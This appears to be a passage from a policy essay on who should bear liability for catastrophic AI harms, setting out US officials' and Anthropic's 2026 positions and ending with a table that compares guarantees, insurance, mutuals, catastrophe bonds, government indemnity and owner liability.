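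The Trump administration has opposed giving developers any protection from liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15 that the best way to guarantee safety was to hold AI's creators liable (Bracken 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). He repeated the point on CNBC the following week and said that the government would not absolve companies of responsibility (Pringle 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*).

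Bessent told the committee that the companies were asking for an exemption, but the evidence is mixed. Bracken notes that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm caused by AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a "narrow waiver" so that companies could hold certain safety conversations, which sounds more like protection from competition law than from liability for accidents.

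A capped guarantee is compatible with Bessent's position because the cap limits only what the guarantor owes, and the developer remains liable for everything. A law modeled on Price-Anderson would be harder to reconcile with that position because Price-Anderson caps the industry's liability, and so would a government indemnity, even one provided for a fee. But Bessent's approach doesn't solve the judgment-proof problem, in which a developer can't pay all the damages it owes.

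At a Senate hearing on September 30, the Republican senator Josh Hawley promoted a planned bill to make technology companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). This put him at odds with much of his party.

Anthropic set out its own priorities on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes that legislation cover risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how far AI can speed up its own development, and the overall pace of progress. All five principles aim to prevent accidents, and none covers who pays for them.

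Some of these ideas could still improve a guarantee. Ortutay reports that Amodei wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" and wants government agencies, or outside organizations they license, to carry out mandatory tests (*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). A guarantor could use the test results without sending a competitor's engineers into the developer. Weil's objection would apply if developers chose and paid the outside testers, but a guarantor with $10 billion at stake could insist on choosing them itself.

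### The alternatives side by side

| Arrangement | Who would monitor | What the monitor could lose | Main problem with its monitoring | Who bears losses above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped guarantee | A parent or investor, which may know the developer well | The cap, plus any shares it owns | It may profit from a fast release | Victims |
| Mandatory insurance | An insurer and the experts it hires | The policy limit, less what other insurers cover | It has few past accidents to learn from and wants to keep its customer | The developer, then victims |
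| Developers' mutual | Specialist staff | The members' pooled money | Its owners are the companies it inspects | The developer, then victims |
| Shared residual liability | Rival developers with strong technical skills | A share of the excess, with no cap | Rivals keep secrets from each other and can't give each other orders | Victims, once the whole industry runs out of money |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors, who rely on a modeling firm | The money in the trust | Each investor has a small stake and no access | The developer, then victims |
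| Government indemnity for a fee | A public agency | Public money | It may lack expertise and face pressure to charge too little | Victims, if the indemnity has a cap |
| Unlimited liability for controlling owners | The owners, who already run the firm | Everything they own | They may be overconfident or hide their wealth | Victims, once the owners run out of money |
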